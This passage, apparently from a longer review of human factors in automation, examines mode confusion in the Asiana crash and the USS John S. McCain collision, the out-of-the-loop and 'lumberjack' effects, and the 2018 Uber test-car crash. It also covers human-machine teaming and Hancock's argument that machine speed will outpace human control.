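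The crew's misjudged descent explains why they were busy and the aircraft was high, but it does not settle the question in Boeing's favour, because a pilot who understood hold mode would have known that he had to add the power himself. The accident is therefore good evidence that wider automation can turn a small misunderstanding into a late response. It provides little evidence about faster action, since the autothrottle had stopped doing anything.

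### USS John S. McCain

On August 21, 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Few of the crew understood the new steering system they were using, so the collision is a test case for faster rollout.

T. Christian Miller, Megan Rose and others, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the Navy wanted a bridge that as few as three people could run. The new system replaced traditional controls with touch screens and combined data from radar and digital maps. Technicians installed it on the McCain in 2016. The system raised 63 alerts in August 2017 alone, most of them about steering, and the captain came to distrust it.

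The captain often ran the system in backup manual mode, which he thought gave him more direct control. In normal mode, steering moves from one console to another only after sailors at both press a button to agree. Backup mode removes this safeguard so that sailors elsewhere can take over if an attack destroys the bridge. Neither the captain nor the Navy clearly understood the danger, and the ship's copy of the manual was three years out of date.

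That morning, Dakota Bordeaux was controlling both steering and speed. The captain saw that he was struggling and ordered him to keep steering while Dontrius Mitchell, at the next console, took over the speed. During the transfer, somebody also moved the steering to Mitchell's console. Bordeaux turned the wheel, saw no response and reported a loss of steering. Each console showed which station had control in a small box of green text, but neither man noticed it.

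The crew then confused a second pair of modes. Sailors can join the throttles of the ship's two propeller shafts so that changing one changes both. The throttles separated during the transfer. Mitchell recalled ticking the box to rejoin them, but the ship's logs showed that they were still separate. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell therefore slowed only the left shaft, and the ship swung left towards the tanker.

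The collision came three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's report. The steering had worked throughout. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker, the crew could have restored control by pressing an emergency override button when steering seemed to fail, and would probably have avoided the collision. They had enough time to press it, provided that someone understood the problem or remembered the button.

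Most of the people involved had little training on the system. The chief petty officer responsible for training the others had received less than an hour of instruction. The sailor supervising Bordeaux and Mitchell had come from a ship without the system and had received no formal training on it. Bordeaux had been in the Navy for about six months and had steered the ship alone six times. The NTSB found that the training did not ensure that the crew could transfer control of steering and speed between consoles, and that the written procedures did not explain how to do so.

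These findings fit the argument about faster rollout well, although the Navy was installing the new system slowly. It had first sailed a destroyer with the system in 2011 and could convert only three or four ships a year. Technicians kept improving the system as they went, so the controls differed between ships. The rollout was fast only relative to the training, which had fallen behind even this slow schedule.

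The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the sailors were acutely fatigued. But the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) names the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because it led to the poor training and procedures. If the Navy had drilled the crew in transferring control and using the override, the same screens might well have been safe enough that night. The evidence for a rollout problem is stronger here than in the Asiana crash, because the 777 was a well-established aircraft.

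In shipping, Man, Lundh and MacKinnon argue in *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology* (2018) that new technology arrives on board much faster than rules develop and disrupts the way crews traditionally learn. The paper reviews concepts and does not measure how much harm this does.

The Navy changed the training and the equipment. It issued new instructions on the steering system to its destroyers and surveyed their crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to install the first physical throttles in summer 2020. ProPublica's article describes a seven-year plan to refit 32 destroyers and put the improved controls on new ones. Engineers also set out to make screens more alike, so that a sailor moving to another ship would find the heading in the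 same place.

### Cars

A partly automated car can confuse its driver in a similar way. One function may control the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead while another steers. If the steering function switches off because the lane markings have faded, the speed control may stay on, and the driver may assume from the steady speed that the car is still steering.

Mica Endsley, whose three-part definition of situation awareness is the most widely used, kept a record of her own driving in a Tesla Model S for six months. In *Autonomous Driving Systems* (2017), she reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes and difficulty forming an accurate idea of how the car worked. Her record covers only one driver and one car, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But Endsley had studied automation for decades and was watching for problems, so an ordinary driver would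 probably have found the car harder to understand.

Drivers also get much less preparation than pilots. Airlines train pilots on each type of aircraft, yet many pilots in the 2012 study still needed months of flying to feel comfortable. Someone who buys or rents a car can switch on its steering assistance without any training, and manufacturers can change how that assistance behaves through a software update. This makes cars an obvious place to look for the effects of faster rollout, although Endsley's diary cannot separate them from the effects of the design.

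### Better displays, fewer modes and training

Mode confusion is easier to fix than many of the problems critics raise, because designers can change the display, the modes or the training without giving up the automation.

The evidence is best for displays. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested whether pilots in a simulator would notice mode changes they had not commanded. Pilots who felt a vibration when the mode changed detected more changes, and responded faster, than pilots who had only a visual signal. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks. Physical throttles may help for a related reason. Task & Purpose reports that, according to the NTSB, they give immediate feedback by touch and make it easier to tell whether two propellers are turning at the same speed.

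Operators can miss a mode change even when it is shown on a screen. On the Asiana flight, "HOLD" appeared on the pilots' displays, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds, but none of the three men in the cockpit noticed the change. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens had already found the same problem in an eye-tracking experiment with 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots, reported in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and height much more than at the mode display. They often missed automatic mode changes, and when they read a mode, they did not always work out what it meant for the aircraft.

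A warning about a mode's effects can also come too late. On the Asiana flight, the 777's low-speed alert sounded just as the last chance to abandon the landing was passing. The alert was designed for cruising flight, where an aircraft has plenty of height to recover. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked for experts to develop requirements for alerts suited to each phase of flight. Its accident report suggests that a landing alert may need to account for speed, height and how long the engines take to respond.

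Removing or restricting a dangerous mode avoids relying on the operator to notice it. After the McCain collision, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with the new system use its computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, which would keep the two-button safeguard in place. This advice contradicts the captain's intuition that less automation is safer in crowded water. It also suggests that the number of modes matters less than whether the operator can enter a dangerous one without realising it.

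Training can correct false beliefs, but a warning alone may not be enough. One Asiana ground instructor told investigators that the trainee was among the students he had warned about the autothrottle. According to the Informa Markets article, however, the instructor who taught the class did not understand the problem himself. If the warning was given, the trainee either forgot it or could not apply it under pressure. Bramble described reduced monitoring of automated functions under a heavy workload as "difficult to eliminate through practice and training".

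The NTSB concluded that both simpler design and better training could reduce errors like the trainee's. It recommended showing 777 pilots the situations in which the autothrottle does not protect them, and it asked for an expert panel to identify the best methods of teaching automation. For the McCain's successors, it wanted sailors to demonstrate that they could transfer control between every pair of consoles. Unlike an hour of instruction, this would test the skill the McCain's crew lacked.

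## Slow takeovers by operators out of the loop, from 1995

An operator who knows every mode of a system can still take over from it too slowly. The Asiana trainee was mistaken about his autothrottle, but someone who has watched a machine make decisions for an hour may simply not know what to do next, and has to work it out before time runs out. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. They have measured it since the 1990s and still disagree about whether it affects experienced professionals as much as novices.

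### A navigator that stops working

In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on a navigation task in the journal *Human Factors*. Participants worked with an expert system, a rule-based program that makes decisions in a narrow field, and kept varying amounts of control. Then the expert system failed and they had to navigate without it. Low situation awareness went together with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control participants had kept.

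Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons for the loss. People may stop paying attention because they trust the machine or find it dull to watch. The machine may also change the feedback they get, so that they no longer see or feel the results of an action. Or they may look at the right information but process it passively, because they do not have to use it to make a decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

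An alarm can regain the attention of an operator who has stopped looking, but it helps much less when the operator was watching all along without having to think about what the numbers meant. The generation effect also suggests that watching is a poor substitute for deciding. The experiment is weaker evidence about skill loss, which probably takes much longer to develop than a laboratory task lasts.

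If passive processing is the trouble, leaving people some of the choices should help. Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. But situation awareness rose at higher levels of automation. Endsley later attributed this to automation freeing attention, which people can use to understand the situation as long as they have nothing else to do. When experimenters give them a second task, the advantage disappears.

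An experiment on weapon control more directly supports sharing the work between operator and computer. In the partial automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. Operators need to respond quickly while monitoring to have any chance of recovering well from a failure, though a quick response does not guarantee a good recovery.

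### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens named the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves routine work but worsens the outcome when the automation fails.

The main evidence is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), which combined data from 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people coped worse with failures. The harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. At the waterworks, this would mean going from software that warns Marta of a coming shortage to software that picks which pump to start.

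Most participants in these 18 experiments were new to their task. Experimenters in this field also tend to schedule failures at random, so people cannot learn when to expect one. Real equipment often fails in recognisable circumstances, such as bad weather or a worn sensor, and experienced operators watch it more closely then. The laboratory effect could therefore be too large. But experimenters tend to include several failures in one session, and people who miss the first are better at catching the next. An operator who sees one failure in five years never gets that practice, so the laboratory effect could also be too small.

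Even a real lumberjack effect does not show that more automation is a mistake. Made-up figures for 10,000 nights at the waterworks show why.

| | Software recommends, Marta acts | Software acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a routine error | 20 | 5 |
| Nights when the software fails | 10 | 10 |
| Failures Marta does not catch in time | 2 | 5 |
| **Bad nights in total** | **22** | **10** |

Marta misses half of the failures when the software acts and only a fifth when it recommends, which is a strong lumberjack effect. The company still has fewer than half as many bad nights when the software acts. Letting it act prevents 15 routine errors, but Marta misses three more failures, so it is the better choice only if an uncaught failure is less than five times as bad as a routine error. A burst main would probably be worse than that.

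Critics of automation therefore need to know the size of the effect as well as its direction, and how often failures happen and what they cost. Experiments can estimate how often operators miss a failure, but the frequency and cost of failures have to come from the plant's own data.

### Professionals in a nuclear simulator

In a study published in *Human Factors* in 2020, Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested for the lumberjack effect in professional operators. Eight crews of three worked in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room. An automated aid helped them carry out a checklist, doing a different share of the work in each of four conditions. Every scenario included a valve that stuck open. The crews handled the fault about as well with more automation as with less, and their situation awareness scores rose as automation increased.

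Jamieson and Skraaning had already doubted that laboratory findings could predict performance in complex workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, they drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot scale up from simple systems to complex ones. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from the results.

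Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 that the study could neither confirm nor refute the effect. Endsley later agreed with most of their objections and added others. The most serious objection is that the study had only eight crews. With so few, a difference between two conditions will usually be statistically significant only if its average is larger than its spread from crew to crew. Such a study could miss a smaller effect, even one that matters a great deal in a nuclear plant.

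The measure of situation awareness was also weak. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight features of the process, such as a pressure or a level. By then they had probably worked out what had happened, so their answers are poor evidence of what they understood when the valve stuck. Each crew also met a stuck valve four times. They could hardly have been surprised after the first, and Jamieson and Skraaning did not report whether the order of the scenarios affected the results.

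When the automation did more of the work, the operators performed well on the objective measures but reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty staying in the loop. Such ratings can be wrong, but experienced operators are skilled at managing their workload, and they may have sensed that they had less spare capacity for a harder shift.

Endsley also argued that the task was unlikely to produce the effect. The crews had only a checklist to work through, and the aid may have shown clearly what it was doing. Earlier studies had found larger problems when operators had continuous control or a second task, and smaller ones when displays were clear. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. If the effect can disappear when a crew has one task and a good display, then designers can do something about it, and the findings of the 18 experiments do not apply to all automation.

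Three other studies often come up in the dispute because they also failed to find a statistically significant effect:

- Calhoun and colleagues tested six people. More automation went with slower performance when the automation was unreliable (p = 0.16).
- Cummings and Mitchell had only three people at each level of automation. Performance was worse at a high level (p = 0.07).
- Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 experienced air traffic controllers with a program that detects conflicts between aircraft. It helped them when it worked (p = 0.01). When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than without it (p = 0.14).

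A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. None of the three results for failure has a p-value that low, though all three are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. They are weak evidence either way, but slightly better evidence for the effect than against it.

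Jamieson and Skraaning hold that the burden of proof lies with those who predict the effect. Endsley answers that the claim is about probability, so a few studies without the effect cannot disprove it. She is right about that, but a claim that no negative result can disprove is not much use to designers, who need to know how likely the harm is. Studies could report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor above 10 in favour of "no effect" would be strong evidence that the effect is absent, whereas a large p-value may only mean that the study was too small.

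### What counts as a failure

One of Wickens's objections was that the valve failed in the nuclear study but the automation didn't. Endsley disagreed on this point because many real emergencies begin in the equipment that the automation depends on. At the waterworks, for example, Marta's software worked as designed and the sensor was at fault.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, published by Skraaning and Jamieson in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2024, distinguishes three kinds of failure. In an elementary failure, the automation itself breaks, for instance through a programming error or a loss of power. In a systemic failure, other parts of the system cause the automation to go wrong, as when a sensor feeds it bad data. In an interaction breakdown, the design does not suit the people who use it, for example because it does not show them which mode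 the automation is in. Skraaning and Jamieson held that experimenters had studied elementary failures almost exclusively.

Skraaning and Jamieson's main examples of systemic failure come from aviation, including the Boeing 737 MAX, in which a faulty sensor triggered a new automatic function. Nancy Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, endorses the idea but considers it too narrow. The 737 MAX accident also depended on Boeing not having drawn attention to the new function. Skraaning and Jamieson left human and organisational slips out of their scheme, but Cooke would include them, because a bad design or outdated training can cause a slip that looks like the operator's own. She also mentions updates to Tesla cars, which roll out too quickly for training to keep up.

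Endsley objected that the categories overlap and mix causes with effects. An operator's wrong idea of the system might come from poor training or from needlessly complicated software. She also saw no evidence that people respond differently to each kind of failure. The cause may make little difference during an emergency, because the operator's first job is to get the system back to a steady state, often by switching the automation off. But the cause can determine whether switching it off helps. Marta could take manual control of the pumps, but her sensor would still show the wrong pressure.

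At least one experiment found that people respond differently to different kinds of failure. Cooke describes a study by Demir and colleagues in which three-person teams flew a simulated reconnaissance drone and photographed targets. When part of a display failed, the team members passed the missing information to each other and carried on. In other trials, one team member was a confederate who pretended to be an AI and deliberately misunderstood requests. The two real participants could only keep repeating the request, and they often gave up and missed the photograph. Some assumed they were at fault, because they thought an AI should know the task better than a beginner. A person who thinks this way will be slow to take over, even when watching closely.

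### Counting accidents

The defenders of the lumberjack effect also point to accidents, which happen to experienced people doing real work. In 2019, Valerie Gawron documented 26 accidents and incidents in aviation that involved automation. Endsley sorted them by the problem the crew had:

| Problem | Share of the 26 events |
|---|---|
| Confusion about what the automation was doing | 27% |
| Out of the loop, or poor situation awareness | 58% |
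| Difficulty directing the automation | 36% |

The shares total 121 percent because some events involved more than one problem. The first category includes the mode confusion seen in the Asiana crash. The first two percentages correspond to seven and fifteen of the 26 events, but no whole number of events gives 36 percent, so the last figure may be based on a slightly different total. Endsley also found complex automation logic that behaved unexpectedly or unsuitably in 61 percent of cases, and erroneous inputs in only 8 percent. On these figures, bad data of the kind Skraaning and Jamieson emphasised is a real but uncommon cause.

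The list shows that trained crews can fall out of the loop outside the laboratory, with serious results. It cannot show how often this happens, because that would require counting the flights on which crews lost track of the automation and recovered, and few of those leave any record. It also cannot show whether automation makes flying more dangerous, because it leaves out the crashes of aircraft flown by hand and the crashes that automation prevented.

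The lumberjack effect is a claim about degrees of automation, so testing it on accidents would require comparing the outcomes of similar failures in aircraft with more and less automation. The categories also depend on judgement. Investigators know that the crew responded too late, and may infer from this that they had poor situation awareness. If so, using poor awareness to explain the delay is circular. Endsley, who did the sorting, is also one of the main advocates of the idea that the figures support.

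### The critique from Delft

If accidents are hard to interpret and professional crews are hard to recruit, most of the evidence will still come from laboratories. De Winter and Eisma (2024), of Delft University of Technology, argue in *Ergonomics & Human factors* that much of this work is not worth doing. They complain that researchers in their own discipline repeat convenient experiments, use vague concepts and have almost no influence on the products they warn about.

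De Winter and Eisma's main example is research on drivers who take over from automated cars. In hundreds of studies, researchers have put people in a driving simulator, let the car drive itself and then sounded a request to take over. Drivers typically have 5 to 7 seconds to prevent an accident. This is Level 3 automation, in which the driver may look away until the car signals for help. De Winter and Eisma say that such cars did not really exist in 2024, apart from systems that worked only in traffic jams on selected roads.

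Cars with Level 2 automation steer and control their speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. The driver may need to take over within about one second, often without a warning because the car has not detected a problem. De Winter and Eisma call these silent takeovers and say that researchers have hardly studied them. A Level 4 car drives itself within a defined area. If it gets stuck, it often stops and a remote operator sorts out the problem.

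Distances make the difference clearer. At 70 miles per hour, the limit on British motorways, a car covers about 31 metres every second.

| Time allowed | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 31 metres |
| 5 seconds | 156 metres |
| 7 seconds | 219 metres |

A driver in a typical simulator study therefore has between 150 and 220 metres in which to look up, understand the road and act. In a silent takeover, the driver may have only the length of a few lorries. These distances reflect the time drivers are given, not the time they take, so they do not show how many would succeed. But a driver who needs three seconds would have ample time in the simulator study and too little in the silent takeover, and even a large set of results from such studies would not show this.

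The critique also affects the concepts behind the lumberjack effect. De Winter and Eisma cite analyses by Bakdash and colleagues, in which situation awareness scores correlated only moderately with performance after the analysts corrected for selective reporting. They add that the most popular workload questionnaire asks mainly about the demands of the task, although textbooks define workload differently. Endsley has cited studies in which people with better situation awareness took over sooner after a failure. A moderate correlation is consistent with those studies, but it means that measuring a fall in awareness is a weak substitute for measuring the takeover itself.

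These disputes are hard to settle because little of the data is public. De Winter and Eisma report that only a small share of papers in their field's journals follow open-science practices such as publishing the data. Endsley complained, for example, that Jamieson and Skraaning had not reported the trends in the results of their nuclear study. With the raw scores, anyone could check whether the crews leaned towards the lumberjack effect and calculate a Bayes factor. De Winter and Eisma still expect the field's findings to replicate reasonably well, because its methods resemble those of cognitive psychology more than those of social psychology, where many results did not hold up.

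They are less careful when they argue that the warnings about automated driving have proved wrong. They note that sales of Teslas and other cars with automated driving keep rising, with no sign of a significant increase in fatal accidents. They also cite a study in which Tesla drivers said that Autopilot made them more attentive, and another in which drivers stayed alert enough to handle difficult situations. The sales and accident totals have the same weakness as Gawron's list, because nobody has divided the accidents by the distance driven in comparable conditions. According to Vasta and Biondi, some earlier studies of partial automation found a marked increase in glances away from the road. American investigators had also already found that a death followed from a silent takeover.

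### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a trained operator behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

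| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object that will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
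| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | |
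| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. It tracked her for more than four seconds before predicting that she would be in the car's path.

The software then held off braking for one second, as its designers had intended. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so when avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software waited one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. It did not alert her when the wait began. If it was too late to prevent the collision after the wait, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

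By a rough calculation from its speed and braking figures, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the one-second wait began. It needed at least 27 metres to stop within the limit Uber had set for automatic braking, and about 21 metres with full braking. Only an operator who braked hard at that moment could have stopped in time, and she would have had to see the danger for herself.

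The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond. Streetlights lit the road, nothing blocked the view, and the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact with the pedestrian already in the next lane. The operator in the car looked up with about one second left. She took nearly all of that second to begin steering and about 1.7 seconds to brake, which is not slow for someone who had been watching something else.

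The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Endsley and Kiris described passive processing, but she was not following the road at all for much of the trip, so the crash is poor evidence that people who watch faithfully still fall out of the loop.

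The Uber crash is better evidence about what people do with the attention automation saves them. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited research showing that people get worse at detecting automation failures as those failures become rarer, and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

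Wider automation had turned a driver into a monitor, but much of the danger came from Uber's decision to make that monitor the main protection in an emergency. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in separate tests on a closed course, a standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

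After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention. It changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and it phased out the one-second wait. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and could brake hard even if this would only soften an impact. The second operator and the monitoring made it more likely that somebody would be watching the road. The braking changes made the car less dependent on that person in the final second, when even a good operator would have had almost no time to act.

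## The machine as teammate and the objection about speed, from 2002

When Uber's software took over the driving in Tempe, the operator's new job was to sit for hours and judge when the program was about to make a mistake, a skill that ordinary driving gives nobody practice at. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, had already objected to planning automation as if people just kept the tasks the machine did not take. They and others began to ask how a machine could work with a person as a teammate would. Peter Hancock later argued that machines were becoming too fast for such teams to last.

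### Why dividing the work was not enough

MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like the one Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. Such a list treats a job as a set of separate tasks, as if an engineer could give one to a machine without changing the others. Dekker and Woods held that automation changes how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A list of who does what is therefore little help in judging whether the arrangement will succeed. They thought the more urgent question about people and machines was "How do we make them get along together?"

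At the waterworks, a list would correctly show that software sets valves faster than Marta does. But once the software sets them, Marta has to keep track of its mode, decide when to distrust it and use a log to work out what it did in the last hour. Nobody did these things before the upgrade, so a list of the old tasks would not include them.

The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* describes a dispute over whether this criticism also invalidates the later scales that rank systems by level of automation. Critics including Dekker and Woods argued that such scales assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley replied that the levels describe ways of sharing control and can change from moment to moment, and that designers have to decide how much to automate in any case.

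Kaber and Endsley have a point, because the company must decide whether its software may open a valve without approval, and wanting Marta and the software to work well together does not settle that. The experiments behind the lumberjack effect also suggest that the amount of automation matters in itself. But two systems with the same level of automation can leave Marta with very different work, depending on how much they show her and how easily she can redirect them.

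### What a team player has to do

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turned those two differences into requirements. Observability means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. Directability means that they can redirect it smoothly when they see a need.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people do when they coordinate with each other. They listed four requirements:

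- **A Basic Compact.** Everyone agrees, usually without saying so, to work towards shared goals and to warn the others before dropping out. A driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to show that he has stopped driving predictably.
- **Mutual predictability.** Each member can anticipate the others well enough to plan.
- **Directability.** Members can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
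- **Common ground.** Members share relevant knowledge and assumptions, and repair them when they drift apart.

Team members can share a display and still lack common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large display that everyone used. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned to make sure.

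Many machines fail to warn their teammates of trouble. An autopilot that corrects for ice on one wing without telling the crew hides the problem, as Bainbridge described, and the pilots may take over late and abruptly. Klein and colleagues wanted the machine to report difficulty before it failed. They did not think ordinary alarms would do this well, because fixed thresholds tend to trigger them too early or too late.

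Some of the requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, and operators may then be reluctant to adapt to it. One way to address this is to let the operator, rather than the machine, decide when to change the level of automation. According to the National Academies, a review of the few studies that compared the two approaches found that operators generally performed better and had a more manageable workload when they decided for themselves. However, operators can become too busy to make that decision.

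Coordination also takes time and energy. Team members have to send signals, read them and check on each other, and Klein and colleagues asked them all to limit this effort. A message from the software saves Marta time only if she understands the problem sooner, even after the time spent reading it. This gets harder as the software acts faster, because it has more to report in the same number of minutes.

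Klein and colleagues conceded that no automation of their day, or on the horizon, could enter fully into the kind of compact people make. They imagined that future machines might take part as a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and missing much of its nuance. Language models now use language better than that, but fluency doesn't ensure that a model will warn a colleague when it should. In 2022 the National Academies still listed ways of supporting collaboration on shared tasks as a research gap.

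Klein and colleagues reasoned their ten challenges from examples of accidents and human teamwork. They did not measure how much meeting each one would improve a team's results, so a designer who can meet only some of them has no ranking to help choose.

### Hancock's argument about speed

Hancock had blamed designers for the vigilance decrement, and he came to doubt that they would do better with autonomous systems. In *Imposing Limits On Autonomous Systems* (2017), he called for constraints that favour people but was not optimistic about society's response. He developed the argument over several papers, and by 2023 he regarded collaboration between people and autonomous systems as a passing phase.

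| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Tools change faster than people do | Empirical |
| Training and selecting people can close only part of the gap | Empirical |
| Autonomous systems need not act on human time scales | A claim about what is possible |
| Nobody is building in limits that would make them do so | Empirical, and true or false at a given date |
| Where speed is the main aim, errors speed up too | Conditional, and open to testing |
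| People will eventually have no place in any control loop | Forecast |

The evidence that tools outpace people comes from de Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*. They fitted a curve to 247 estimates of the brain size of humans and their ancestors, where *t* is millions of years before the present:

**brain size in cm³ = 1454.4 × e^(−0.485*t*)**

On this curve, the human brain has grown by less than one cubic centimetre in a thousand years. For technology, they used the inventor Ray Kurzweil's list of milestones, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. Each gap between milestones is about 60 percent shorter than the one before.

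De Winter and Hancock acknowledge that the two curves have different units and so cannot be compared directly. Another problem is that people listing milestones today will think of recent ones more easily than ancient ones. Operators can also learn to cope with a new machine without needing bigger brains.

Their evidence on learning is more useful. In a study by Seibel, a participant pressed keys to match patterns of lights over 75,000 trials, and the average response time fell from 1.2 seconds to 0.4. For much of that time it followed a power law, where *N* is the number of trials:

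**time in seconds = 12.33 × *N*^(−0.32)**

Under this formula, halving the response time takes nearly nine times as much practice. The participant stopped improving after about 40,000 trials, presumably because nerves and muscles limit how fast a person can respond. A person who relied on practice alone would soon fall behind a machine that doubles its speed every few years.

De Winter and Hancock conclude that training, strict procedures and careful selection can each improve performance about threefold. One of their cases is bricklayers who went from 120 to 350 bricks an hour by cutting out needless movements. The threefold figure is less solid because their cases measure different things. For selection, they simulated a test that predicts job performance moderately well. In the simulation, 77 percent of applicants in the top tenth did above-average work, against 24 percent in the bottom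 tenth. This is a threefold difference in the chance of hiring a good worker, while the bricklaying case measures how fast people work.

Training can also save time by improving decisions. De Winter and Hancock describe an experiment in which 24 people repeatedly took over from an automated car to avoid an obstacle. They gradually learned that they could change lanes instead of braking hard. Training can therefore prepare people better even if there is a limit to how fast they can move.

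Hancock's argument also conflates faster rollout with faster action. Faster rollout widens the gap between new tools and the people who use them, and a company could fix that by waiting until its operators had caught up. Waiting does not help operators keep up with a machine that acts in milliseconds.

### Does speed multiply errors?

Hancock's claim about error comes from *Neuroergonomics*, a 2019 article on the study of the brain at work. He worried that a device that turned brain signals directly into actions might carry out a passing thought before the person had time to reject it. If the device controlled a weapon, nobody could undo the result.

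Extending the claim to automation in general takes some arithmetic. The number of mistakes a machine makes before anyone stops it is roughly

**actions per minute × operator lag in minutes × share of actions that are wrong.**

Suppose Marta's lag is seven minutes. Software that acts twice a minute takes 14 actions in that time, and software that acts 20 times a minute takes 140. If mistakes are isolated, the faster software does no more harm as long as it makes a tenth as many mistakes per action. But a stuck sensor can make almost every action wrong until someone intervenes, however accurate the software is on ordinary nights. Hancock's claim therefore holds best for faults that persist and for actions that nobody can reverse.

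A slower machine can also be dangerous. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, points out that a driverless vehicle sometimes has no time to consult a person before acting to avoid an accident. Uber had built a delay into its software, partly to give the operator a chance to take over, and the car lost a second of braking as a result.

That delay is also evidence against the claim that nobody builds in limits, as are the rules that make nuclear plants prove their operators have enough time. Hancock had a stronger case when he complained in 2019 that society was not writing even informal conventions for the link between brains and machines. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that would state how much autonomy an agent has, based on the role its user plays. These would help govern what agents may do but would not by themselves slow the agents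 down.

The forecast that people will disappear from control loops does not follow from any of these premises. In 2021, de Winter and Hancock expected supervisory control to remain the norm for decades, and they noted that full automation was still rare outside closed systems such as lifts and dishwashers. Two years later, writing alone, Hancock said that the age of the human worker was waning. He moved from the first position to the second because of a view about money. He and de Winter had already argued that people could design good ways of working with robots but will not do so as long as profit comes first.

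### Replies from ergonomists

Some of Hancock's colleagues expect people to stay involved. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a news report on a paper by Endsley, describes her view that people will have to oversee, direct and step into the work of autonomous systems for the foreseeable future. The University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) goes further, claiming that human control is always possible, so the open questions are what form it takes and how to assure it. That claim is defensible only because "control" can mean so many things. For example, deciding in advance where a driverless car may operate is a form of control, but it does not help when a pedestrian is one second away.

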